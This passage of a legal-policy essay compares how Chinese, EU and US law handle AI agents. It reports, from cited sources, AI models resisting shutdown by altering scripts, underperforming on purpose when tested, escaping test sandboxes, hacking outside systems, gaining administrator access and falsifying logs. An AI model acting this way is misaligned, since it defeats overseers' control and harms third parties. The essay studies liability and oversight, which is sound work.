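The standards are more specific about agents. TC260's 90-page report identifies 11 security threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, with countermeasures for each. It focuses on practical problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that set off others. The report proposes eight new standards and prioritises six of them for the next year or two. They would cover testing, secure connections between agents, and the classification of uses by risk. AI Safety in China expects a basic security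 framework to come first.

The report came after a series of official warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers.

In June the authorities published China's first national standard on how agents connect with one another. The standard, GB/Z 185-2026, consists of seven documents covering an identity system for agents, how they describe their abilities and how they find one another. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, compares the identity system to an ID card.

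In China, "GB" marks a mandatory standard, "GB/T" a recommended one, and "GB/Z" technical guidance. Legal 500 concludes that companies must now build permission controls and audit trails into their agents. These measures are sensible, but technical guidance can't require them. A common identity system would help a shop find out whose agent had placed an order, but it would be less useful against an agent that guesses a password, because the agent can do that without identifying itself.

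TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the document that deals most directly with unspecified behaviour. It has a risk category for models that depart from expected behaviour, for example by taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers or refusing instructions. Its examples include models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolated environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example appears to refer to the summer's incidents. A separate category covers agents that start a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task.

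In its commentary on the May Opinions, Geopolitechs reported that many Chinese experts thought fears about loss of control assumed agents with unlimited resources and permissions. The experts argued that people could always limit spending, restrict access or shut the system down. Four months later, TC260 described models that interfere with shutdown, a noticeable change in emphasis.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 does not mandate controls, although Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, wrote that it "mandates" them. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 compiled it under the CAC's guidance to build consensus and improve the ability to prevent risks. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that it was not mandatory but gave regulators a yardstick for judging companies.

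Courts could use it in a similar way. In its September 2026 opinion, the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider what precautions a developer could have taken, and a published list makes that easier to show. Voluntary standards may therefore affect companies mainly through ordinary fault liability.

The industry pacts are further from law. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures in the November pact, which a research institute under the industry ministry led. The measures include security and user protection, but also faster use of agents in industry and wider access to the technology, so signatories can partly meet their commitments by selling more agents.

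### SB 53 in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

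SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating emergent behaviour in advance. The company chooses the tests and thresholds itself, so the framework may be weak, but it will be public.

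The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
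- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a security breach involving a model's weights (its numerical settings) that results in death or injury.

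The list also includes loss of control, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escapes its developer's control and wipes out a company's records would not meet that test. The incident could still count as a catastrophic risk that came true, but only if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. For example, a developer would probably have to report its own agent for switching off a monitoring program and falsifying the log while writing software for the developer, if the agent was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If the same agent deceived a customer's monitoring system, this requirement would not apply, because it covers only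 deception of the developer.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A Chinese pact has no comparable effect. The penalty, however, applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought it close to SB 53.

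| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
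| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The shorter deadline is an improvement for others who may be running the same software as the victim. But New York's amendments narrowed what counts as a safety incident. The bill that passed in June 2025 treated a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident, reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. This is very close to the idea of emergent behaviour, and it could have covered a reckless model that deceived nobody, which the final version generally does not. The original maximum penalties were also ten times higher.

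There was a reasonable case for the change. Nationwide developers would have had to classify the same events under two definitions, and agents constantly do small things that users did not request. The requirement of increased risk would have excluded most of those, though some cases would have been disputed. But by the summer of 2026, companies were reporting the kind of event that the original text described.

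### Federal standards and the White House Accord

The federal government has mostly worked on technical standards, which are written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also began a project on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which Kurtz and Krawiecka take as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming. The project covers some of the same problems as the Chinese interconnection documents, such as how a system can tell which agent is contacting it and what that agent is allowed to do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, though companies and courts often treat them as a measure of good practice.

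The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The name is broader than it sounds, since an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, without changing the legal definition (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026).

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before they know the standards the auditors will apply.

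SB 53 lets a company describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require an audit, so outside auditors could still add something. An auditor might have noticed that a supposedly sealed test network was online. But the commitments are voluntary, and SB 53 penalizes a missed deadline only if the company had put the promise in its own framework.

### Permission in China, disclosure in the US

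The Chinese Opinions address unspecified behaviour before an agent acts, when somebody can decide whether it needs permission, while the US state laws address it through what a developer knows about its model and whether the developer tells the authorities.

The Chinese approach suits ordinary harm better. An agent that spends too much or deletes a folder has usually exceeded some permission, and a vendor can prevent many such cases with a spending limit or a confirmation screen. The vendor only has to restrict what the agent can do, without predicting what it will try to do. But the Opinions are not legally binding on vendors, and a permission that the software does not enforce may fail when a model misreads its situation.

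The American approach suits dangers that individual users can't see. One customer may find that an agent has falsified a log, but only the developer can compare thousands of such episodes. A duty to report can alert the state to a dangerous tendency before it causes a disaster. However, the reporting thresholds are so high that most harm falls far below them. If an agent costs 10,000 small businesses $20,000 each in separate accidents, it causes $200 million in damage without one reportable incident.

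China has mandatory incident reporting, but not specifically for AI. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. If an AI agent breaks into a network, that network's operator may have to report it. The authorities would then learn of the break-in, but not necessarily of the model's tendency to do such things. TC260 published voluntary guidance in September 2025 on classifying and responding to AI incidents.

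The essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* urges China to pass binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, partly to make China's calls for international cooperation more credible. Such rules would fill a gap in Chinese law. California could also borrow the Chinese idea of decisions that an agent may never take alone, which would apply to harms much smaller than a catastrophe, but neither addition would compensate people who are harmed.

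### Small developers and open-weight models

One objection is that these rules miss the developers most likely to be careless. A start-up with ten employees can connect someone else's model to a payment system, and anyone can turn an open-weight model, whose weights are public, into an agent.

For the US, the objection is largely right about small companies. A start-up that adds tools to an existing model has used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so neither state law treats it as a frontier developer. Defenders can reply that its agent probably runs on a model from a large company, which is covered. That reply helps if the danger lies in the model, but not if the start-up gave the agent far too many permissions, which is often the more important mistake.

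That is less accurate for China. The ethics-review measures also apply to small developers, and local service centres can do the reviews for companies that lack the staff. The Opinions would classify agents by use, not developer size, so a small company's hospital agent could face filing and testing. The gap is in the low-risk category, where a small vendor of office agents mostly assesses itself.

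Open-weight models are harder to regulate in both countries. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the same framework and model information whether or not it releases the weights. But the developer usually can't see what happens on other people's computers, and it can't report an incident it never hears about. The law's security provisions concern unreleased weights, so they barely apply once the weights are public.

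TC260 notes in its framework that users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no one can repair every copy with a single update. Recalls of open models work badly for the same reason. A vendor can quickly withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a file from thousands of private computers.

The framework has red lines for downloading and using open-source models, according to the programme that interviewed Wen, but they are guidance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found the previous version's answer to open-source risks unsatisfying. Meanwhile, the Opinions encourage companies and universities to build more open-source agents.

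Closed models have weaknesses too. TC260 points out that their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to check. Researchers can look for dangerous tendencies in an open model without the developer's permission, so a disclosure law would be less necessary if every model were open to inspection. But finding a problem doesn't stop people from using the model, so inspection replaces only part of what a recall would do.

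Small developers are still subject to the older laws, including negligence and data protection. Early warning is the main thing the new rules fail to provide in these cases. This is a serious loss with open models, because the people who first see an agent misbehave may have no duty to report it and nobody to report it to.

The American thresholds may also become outdated, for the same reasons as the EU's. A model that would have been reportable in 2026 could fall outside the law in 2029 without any change in the text. The European Commission can adjust its threshold itself, but changing California's takes a new law. The state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

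## One incident under Chinese, EU and US law: who is answerable

Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased AI model's hacking skills in a network it believes is cut off from the internet, but which is connected by mistake. Working as an agent, the model guesses a weak password and gets into a freight company's server. It copies the company's confidential price list and posts it on a public file-sharing site to retrieve later. Nobody told the model to access the company's systems. The company spends $60,000 on investigators and a rebuilt server.

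The incident resembles the security tests of 2026, apart from the price list. The table gives the best answer to each of the four questions if the developer and the freight company are both in China, both in Germany or both in California.

| Question | China | EU, with German law | US, with California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule applies? | Fault liability (Civil Code, Article 1165); ban on intruding into networks (Cybersecurity Law, Article 27) | Duty to reduce systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55), unless the testing exemption applies (Article 2(8)) | Duty of care (Civil Code, section 1714) |
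| Who owes the duty? | The developer, including for its staff's mistakes (Civil Code, Article 1191) | The model's provider (AI Act, Article 3(3)) | The developer, which can't blame the AI (Civil Code, section 1714.46) |
| Which authority can act? | The police (Cybersecurity Law, Article 63) | The European Commission (AI Act, Articles 88 and 91 to 93) | The attorney general (Business and Professions Code, section 17204) |
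| What can the company recover? | Damages (Civil Code, Article 1184) | Damages (German Trade Secrets Act, section 10) | Damages (Civil Code, sections 3333 and 3426.3) |

The article numbers for the Cybersecurity Law are those of the 2016 text, which a later amendment renumbered.

Criminal hacking law is missing from the table because nobody at the developer meant to enter the company's server. China has a partial substitute. Under the 2016 text, the police can fine an organisation up to 1 million yuan (about US$150,000) for an intrusion that doesn't amount to a crime. The organisation avoids the fine if it proves it was not at fault, so the developer would have to explain why its network was online. But it is unclear whether the police would treat an entry that nobody planned as the developer's intrusion.

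In Germany, different laws govern public enforcement and private claims. The Commission can question the developer and fine it, but the freight company gets none of the fine. The company's own claim depends on the price list, because German trade-secret law makes careless infringers pay damages as well as deliberate ones. California's trade-secret law also covers a company that had reason to know it was getting information improperly, so the freight company can avoid arguing over whether changed data counts as property damage.

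### Changing one fact at a time

If the agent also takes a file with 5,000 drivers' names and licence numbers, the earlier answers still hold, and privacy law adds duties that fall mostly on the freight company. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the data protection authority. Under Article 82, the drivers can claim compensation from the company unless it proves that it was not responsible, which is difficult if it had a weak password. Article 69 of China's privacy law also presumes that the company is at fault.

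If the company is large enough to fall under California's privacy act, each driver there could claim at least $100 for poor security. That comes to at least $500,000, more than eight times what the company spent on the break-in, and the company would then have to try to recover the money from the developer. The developer's position under privacy law is less clear because it never decided to collect the file. In the EU, it would probably become a controller once it kept a copy in its test logs to study.

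A similar incident may already have happened. California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

The freight company is worse off under the opposite change, in which the agent logs in, finds nothing useful and leaves without copying or publishing anything. Privacy law and trade-secret law no longer help the company, but it still spends the $60,000 because it has to check what the intruder did. California's hacking law expressly covers the cost of that check, but only if the intruder acted knowingly. Negligence law covers a careless developer but may not cover a purely financial loss. German law has much the same difficulty, so in both California and Germany the company probably bears the cost itself. China's Civil Code protects civil rights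 and interests in general, which gives a court more room to award the money.

If a five-person firm tests an agent it built on an open-weight model, it normally has no duties under Article 55 in the EU because it did not train the model, and the AI Office can't use its powers over model providers against it. The model's original developer may have duties, but it can't see the test. Osmond and Jego argue that when a firm puts an open-weight model into an agent and connects it to a live database, the AI Act provides no clear way to attribute liability for the combination's emergent behaviour.

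They are right about the Act, but the firm that left its test online is an obvious defendant under negligence law. The same is true in China and California. The freight company's difficulty is that the firm has little money. If the firm has $15,000 and no insurance, the freight company recovers at most a quarter of its loss.

Harm that two agents cause together is the hardest case. One developer's agent might find the freight company's password in old public code and post it on a site where agents share notes. Another firm's agent reads the note and logs in. All three systems can hold both firms liable if both were careless, even when a court can't tell whose agent did the damage. Chinese law makes both liable for the whole loss (Civil Code, Article 1170), and German law is similar (Civil Code, section 830). California's Supreme Court reached the same result in 1948, after two hunters fired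 at once and one hit a companion.

But those rules assume that each defendant was careless. Here one agent repeated something that was already public, and the other used a password it came across. Each firm may be able to show that its own tests raised no concerns. The danger came from the two actions together, and neither firm had a clear duty to check for that.

Incident reports might not expose the combination either, because each firm's logs would record only half of what happened. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents for concentrating on failures with one agent and one cause.

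| Changed fact | Missing in China | Missing in the EU, with German law | Missing in the US, with California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent also takes personal data | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent copies and publishes nothing | Nothing, though damages are uncertain | Probably the remedy | Probably the remedy |
| A small firm uses an open-weight model | The remedy, if the firm can't pay | The AI Act's rule and authority; the remedy, if the firm can't pay | The remedy, if the firm can't pay |
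| Two firms' agents act together and neither firm was careless | Anyone who owes damages | Anyone who owes damages | Anyone who owes damages |

### What officials did after the 2026 incidents

In the real cases, officials began to act within months. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first such suit by a US state.

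The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing. According to Stanciuc, the state describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it days later, when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's system for storing passwords and keys.

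Those 80 cases make it harder to call the Hugging Face break-in unforeseeable, although it is not clear how serious most of them were. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. That objection has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins, but it may help the state because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

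Neither of the laws Bonta chose requires an intent to hack. California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Legislators wrote that definition in 1872 with bad smells and blocked rivers in mind, and a state appeals court has since applied it to lead paint. Applying it to an AI company's tests would extend it again. The state will have to show that the danger reached a considerable number of people, and a break-in at one company may not be enough. But the state can also point to the dozens of other organisations that OpenAI has warned about its agents.

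The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted the number of people a company misled instead, and a million misled users would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion. The penalty would go to the public, not to Hugging Face.

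A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI in September, asking the court to stop its agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group relies on California's hacking law and on AB 316, whose section 1714.46 bars a company from blaming its AI (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). In the Amazon case, the appeals court decided that Perplexity's user had accessed Amazon's store. OpenAI's tests had no outside user, so it will have a harder time arguing that somebody else gained access.

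The weak point in LASST's case is proving what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's argument that OpenAI knew hundreds of rogue agents were running without proper safeguards. But a company may know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that they are inside Hugging Face, and section 1714.46 doesn't make up for that missing knowledge. LASST may also have to show its own loss, because the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the hacking law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

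By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents. Bot Mutiny attributes this to Axios, which cited a person familiar with the investigation.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of stonewalling.

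The European Commission was also dissatisfied with what it received. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

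In China, TC260's September framework mentions such break-outs but doesn't deal with any particular company. The developers in these cases were American, so Chinese law would matter mainly if a victim were in China.

Authorities in the EU and the US have therefore treated the break-ins as within their remit, mostly using powers they already had. So far they have made allegations and asked questions. No court has yet settled whether OpenAI owed a duty to the companies whose systems its agents entered.

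### Scoring how far the law reaches

Darapaneni and colleagues tried to put numbers on how much of an AI agent the law covers. In section 10.8 of their October 2026 book, they divide AI systems into eight layers. They call the source data, the information a system retrieves, the model and its output "classical". The "agentic" layers are memory, the agent itself, its actions and the feedback from them. They score each layer from 0 to 3:

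- 0 if no provision covers the layer;
- 1 if the coverage is only indirect or voluntary;
- 2 if a general duty covers it;
- 3 if a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at that layer.

They scored six regimes: the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, the Chinese rules, US federal and state law, NIST's AI frameworks and an international standard for managing AI. The average was 1.9 on the classical layers and 1.0 on the agentic ones. The agent layer averaged only 0.3. Four of the six regimes scored zero on it, and the other two, both voluntary, scored 1.

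| Layer | EU AI Act | China | US federal and state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Retrieval | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Output | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Memory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For these three regimes alone, the averages are 1.9 and 0.8.

The scores reflect the three authors' reading of the rules, and they say the scores are not a measurement. They publish the basis for each score so that readers can change it and recalculate. Some scores need changing. NIST gets a 1 on the agent layer for mentioning agents, but China gets a 0 even though, according to the scoring table, a Chinese framework names them. The China entry also relies on the framework's 2025 version and leaves out the Implementation Opinions of May 2026, which are entirely about agents.

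The United States scores 0 although the table mentions the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is binding law on contracts that electronic agents make. If China and the United States each scored 1, the agent layer would average 0.7, and only two of the six regimes would score 0. The average for all four agentic layers would rise by less than 0.1.

Averaging the scores also treats every step on the scale as equal. As a result, NIST's voluntary frameworks get a higher agentic score (1.2) than the AI Act (1.0). The selection of laws matters even more, because the scoring table lists no computer intrusion statute and its EU column covers only the AI Act. The freight company in Germany got its damages under a trade-secrets law that the scores leave out.

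The scores are therefore good evidence that lawmakers have written more rules for data and models than for agents, but poor evidence that someone harmed by an agent has no claim. Darapaneni and colleagues themselves expect a court to deal with the agent layer in a liability case before legislators do. The two California lawsuits fit that prediction.

### No rule, no duty-holder or no enforcement

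A low score can mean that a rule is missing, but a harm can also go unanswered because a rule applies to nobody on the facts or because nobody enforces it. The 2026 break-ins provide an example of each.

Probably no rule required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported to California's government. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm on a scale that the break-in did not reach. Only the fourth could apply, and it covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

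OpenAI's agents bypassed its restrictions to steal the answers to a test, but it isn't clear that they hid this. Arnold and Llerena think the increased risk would be the hardest part to show, since the incident caused limited financial loss and no injuries. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary. Only legislators can close this gap, and Arnold and Llerena want them to require reports on loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and to cover models that companies use only internally.

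Hacking law requires intent, which nobody in the freight company's case has. The AI Act's reporting duty could have a similar gap. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The agents in that incident ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, and the testing exemption is easier to claim when only an experimental model is involved. A clearer definition of who counts as a provider during testing would solve this without new duties.

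Enforcement is the most likely point of failure in the case of RubyGems, a public repository of software packages that OpenAI's agents also attacked. Article 55 of the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company has less reason to withhold one. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

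The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported, so OpenAI may not have had to report this one. If it was required to, the Commission can already fine it, and another statute would add little.

Victims can also enforce the law by suing, but only if they know what happened. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and Anthropic named none of them publicly (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). In such cases, a company's claim for damages may depend on whether the developer finds the break-in and tells the company.

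## Replacing the patchwork with one AI statute

Each of the older laws covers only its own subject, and the freight company had to rely on a different one in each country. Some lawyers and legislators would therefore prefer a single AI law. Such a law would replace the patchwork only if it removed the older rules, and few proposals would do that. The Chinese proposals would mostly place a general law above the existing ones, while several American proposals would cancel state rules and put little in their place.

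### The case for one statute

A single statute could start with one definition of an AI agent. At present, a Chinese vendor may be a "provider" under the content rules and an "entrusted party" under the privacy law, with different duties under each. With one definition, the vendor would only have to work out once whether the law covers its agent. This would help companies more than victims, and the EU's AI Act already applies to agents without defining them.

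A single statute could also name a single authority. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) describes Chinese regulators for the internet, industry, technology, security and science that often pursue different agendas. A single authority would be most useful when two firms' agents cause harm together, because it could compare both firms' logs. But it would need enough experts, and it would know less about banking or medicine than the agencies it replaced.

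The strongest argument for replacement is that a new law could attach duties to what an agent does, such as paying, deleting, publishing or logging in. Those duties would apply whether or not the deleted files contained personal data, and whatever purpose the vendor had stated. Darapaneni and colleagues found the fewest rules in this area. Still, a legislature could pass a law on agents' actions and leave every older statute in force, so this is an argument for a new rule and not necessarily for replacing the older statutes.

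### Four Chinese drafts

Chinese legal scholars have published at least four drafts of a general AI law, none of them official.

| Draft | First published | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) model law | August 2023 | A "negative list" of AI uses that need a permit; other uses only need to be filed; a national AI office |
| China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) draft | March 2024 | Tiers, with extra duties for "critical AI" and rules for particular settings |
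| Nanjing University basic law | April 2026 | Short statement of principles, with the detail left to later rules |
| Zhejiang University draft | September 2026 | Duties that depend on how well the system fits its task; rules on agents' actions added in November |

*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* contrasts the centralised, precautionary CASS model with the more flexible CUPL draft. Both classify AI largely by what it is or where a company uses it. An office agent would probably not be on a negative list, so neither approach would clearly cover the agent that deleted the packaging line's software.

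The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, while the two earlier drafts are about 30 pages each. According to AI Safety in China, the draft's lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed a basic law alongside three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft bans some uses, lists high-risk ones and gives rights to affected people. Its high-risk category includes systems whose capacity for automated decisions may cause systemic risk, which could cover some agents. But somebody harmed by an agent would have to wait for the later rules to learn how much those rights protect them.

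The Zhejiang draft has 99 articles, down from 174 in an early version. Sun Xiaoxia, who directs the university's institute for digital law, told Red Star News that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgment is and what task it has. The draft has four levels of ability, four of reliability and three of impact. An agent that can delete anything but often misjudges a situation would be a poor match for a shared server. A request to "free up some space" is harder to rate, because it sounds low-impact but its effect depends on what the agent chooses to delete. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test reliability, what counts as a mismatch and how an assessment would affect liability.

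The second version, published on 7 November, comes closest to a law about actions. 杨 (2026) explains in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* that users must be able to set an agent's task, permissions and time limit, and that the agent may not widen them by reinterpreting the task or calling another tool. Transfers, publications, important deletions and control of devices that could have serious or hard-to-reverse consequences need human confirmation or limits set in advance.

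These rules would have helped with several earlier examples. An agent with a firm budget of €800 could not lawfully raise it to €2,400. Whether the sale bound the user would still depend on what authority the shop could see and whether the shop reasonably relied on it. The draft also separates the user's permission from the platform's, much as the US ruling in *Power Ventures* did. A platform that already gives some agents an interface could not refuse a competitor's agent without a good reason, but it would not automatically have to admit an agent that reads the screen and simulates clicks, as Perplexity's did.

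The draft does less for strangers. Each company would be liable according to its fault, control and contribution to the harm, and companies would not be jointly liable merely because several were involved. If the vendor went bankrupt, the bakery with the $200,000 loss would still recover only the firm's share. If nobody was careless, it would still get nothing. 杨 also describes a right for users to request records, normally with an answer within 15 working days, but the bakery was not a user. A single statute could include strict liability or an insurance fund, but under this draft the bakery would still bear those losses.

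### Where the official plan stands

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Chambers notes that later work shifted from a standalone law towards promoting AI's healthy development. In May 2026 the cabinet again put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The national legislature was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It directed the relevant bodies to research and draft such a law but made its review depend on circumstances, Legal Daily reported.

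On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reported Wang also promised faster rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Legal 500 finds no official draft of a comprehensive AI law.

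Meanwhile, legislators have kept adding to old statutes. In August they reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Zhejiang team worked on its draft and two local ordinances for Hangzhou at the same time. The state magazine *Liaowang* describes such local laws as a trial run for national rules.

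### The case for keeping the patchwork

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at CUPL, makes the best-developed argument for targeted rules. In *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), she argues that China has done well to wait for a concrete problem and then regulate the service that causes it. Because the rules on algorithms and content built on one another, regulators could experiment and correct their mistakes. In her view, good governance may depend less on a "unified grand design" than on the ability to respond.

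The dates support Zhang on speed. China's generative AI measures took effect less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, while the EU's high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. But the fastest Chinese response to agents, the Implementation Opinions of May 2026, does not bind vendors. Under Zhang's method, somebody also gets hurt before a rule is made, which is easier to defend for a misleading video than for an irreversible deletion.

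The disagreement is mainly about timing, since Zhang does not reject a general law. She led the group that wrote the CUPL draft and describes the present approach as a step towards a more comprehensive framework.

Two state-media articles of April 2026 were firmer. One said that conditions for unified legislation were "not ripe", and the other that a systematic AI law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS, told Legal Daily that legislators would first need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules work in practice. He also worries that a law meant to cover everything would end up as a set of empty principles.

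Legislators can meet the last two of Zhi's conditions with research. The first may never be met, since AI will probably still be changing in ten years, and by then companies will have built a great deal around the existing rules. The worry about rigidity is more serious. Supporters of a single statute have to choose between a 13-page basic law, which would last because it settles very little, and a law precise enough to establish whom the bakery can sue, which would need regular amendment.

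Chinese companies made a more practical objection, telling officials that the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information were enough and that American limits on chip exports made growth the priority. MLex found lawmakers receptive. In 2024 Wang Hongyu, who led the legislature's research on AI, favoured using existing law and judicial interpretation, with "small, flexible, and fast" rules for the remaining problems. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 took roughly that approach. Companies do not always favour the patchwork, though. Scholars told Caixin that the first Zhejiang draft responded to complaints about duplicate compliance and too many procedures before launch.

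American defenders of existing law say it is technology-neutral. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook argued that horse sales, kicks and veterinary malpractice did not need a separate "law of the horse", and that general rules would suit the internet too. In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

This is largely right about negligence and consumer protection, which depend on what a company did, not which tool it used. It is wrong about rules that depend on a person doing the act, such as employers' liability and hacking law. Those rules apply the same way whether the person uses a pencil or a computer, but not when a program does the person's job.

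### Pre-emption in the United States

Most American attempts to replace the patchwork rely on pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The table shows what each would remove and what it would add.

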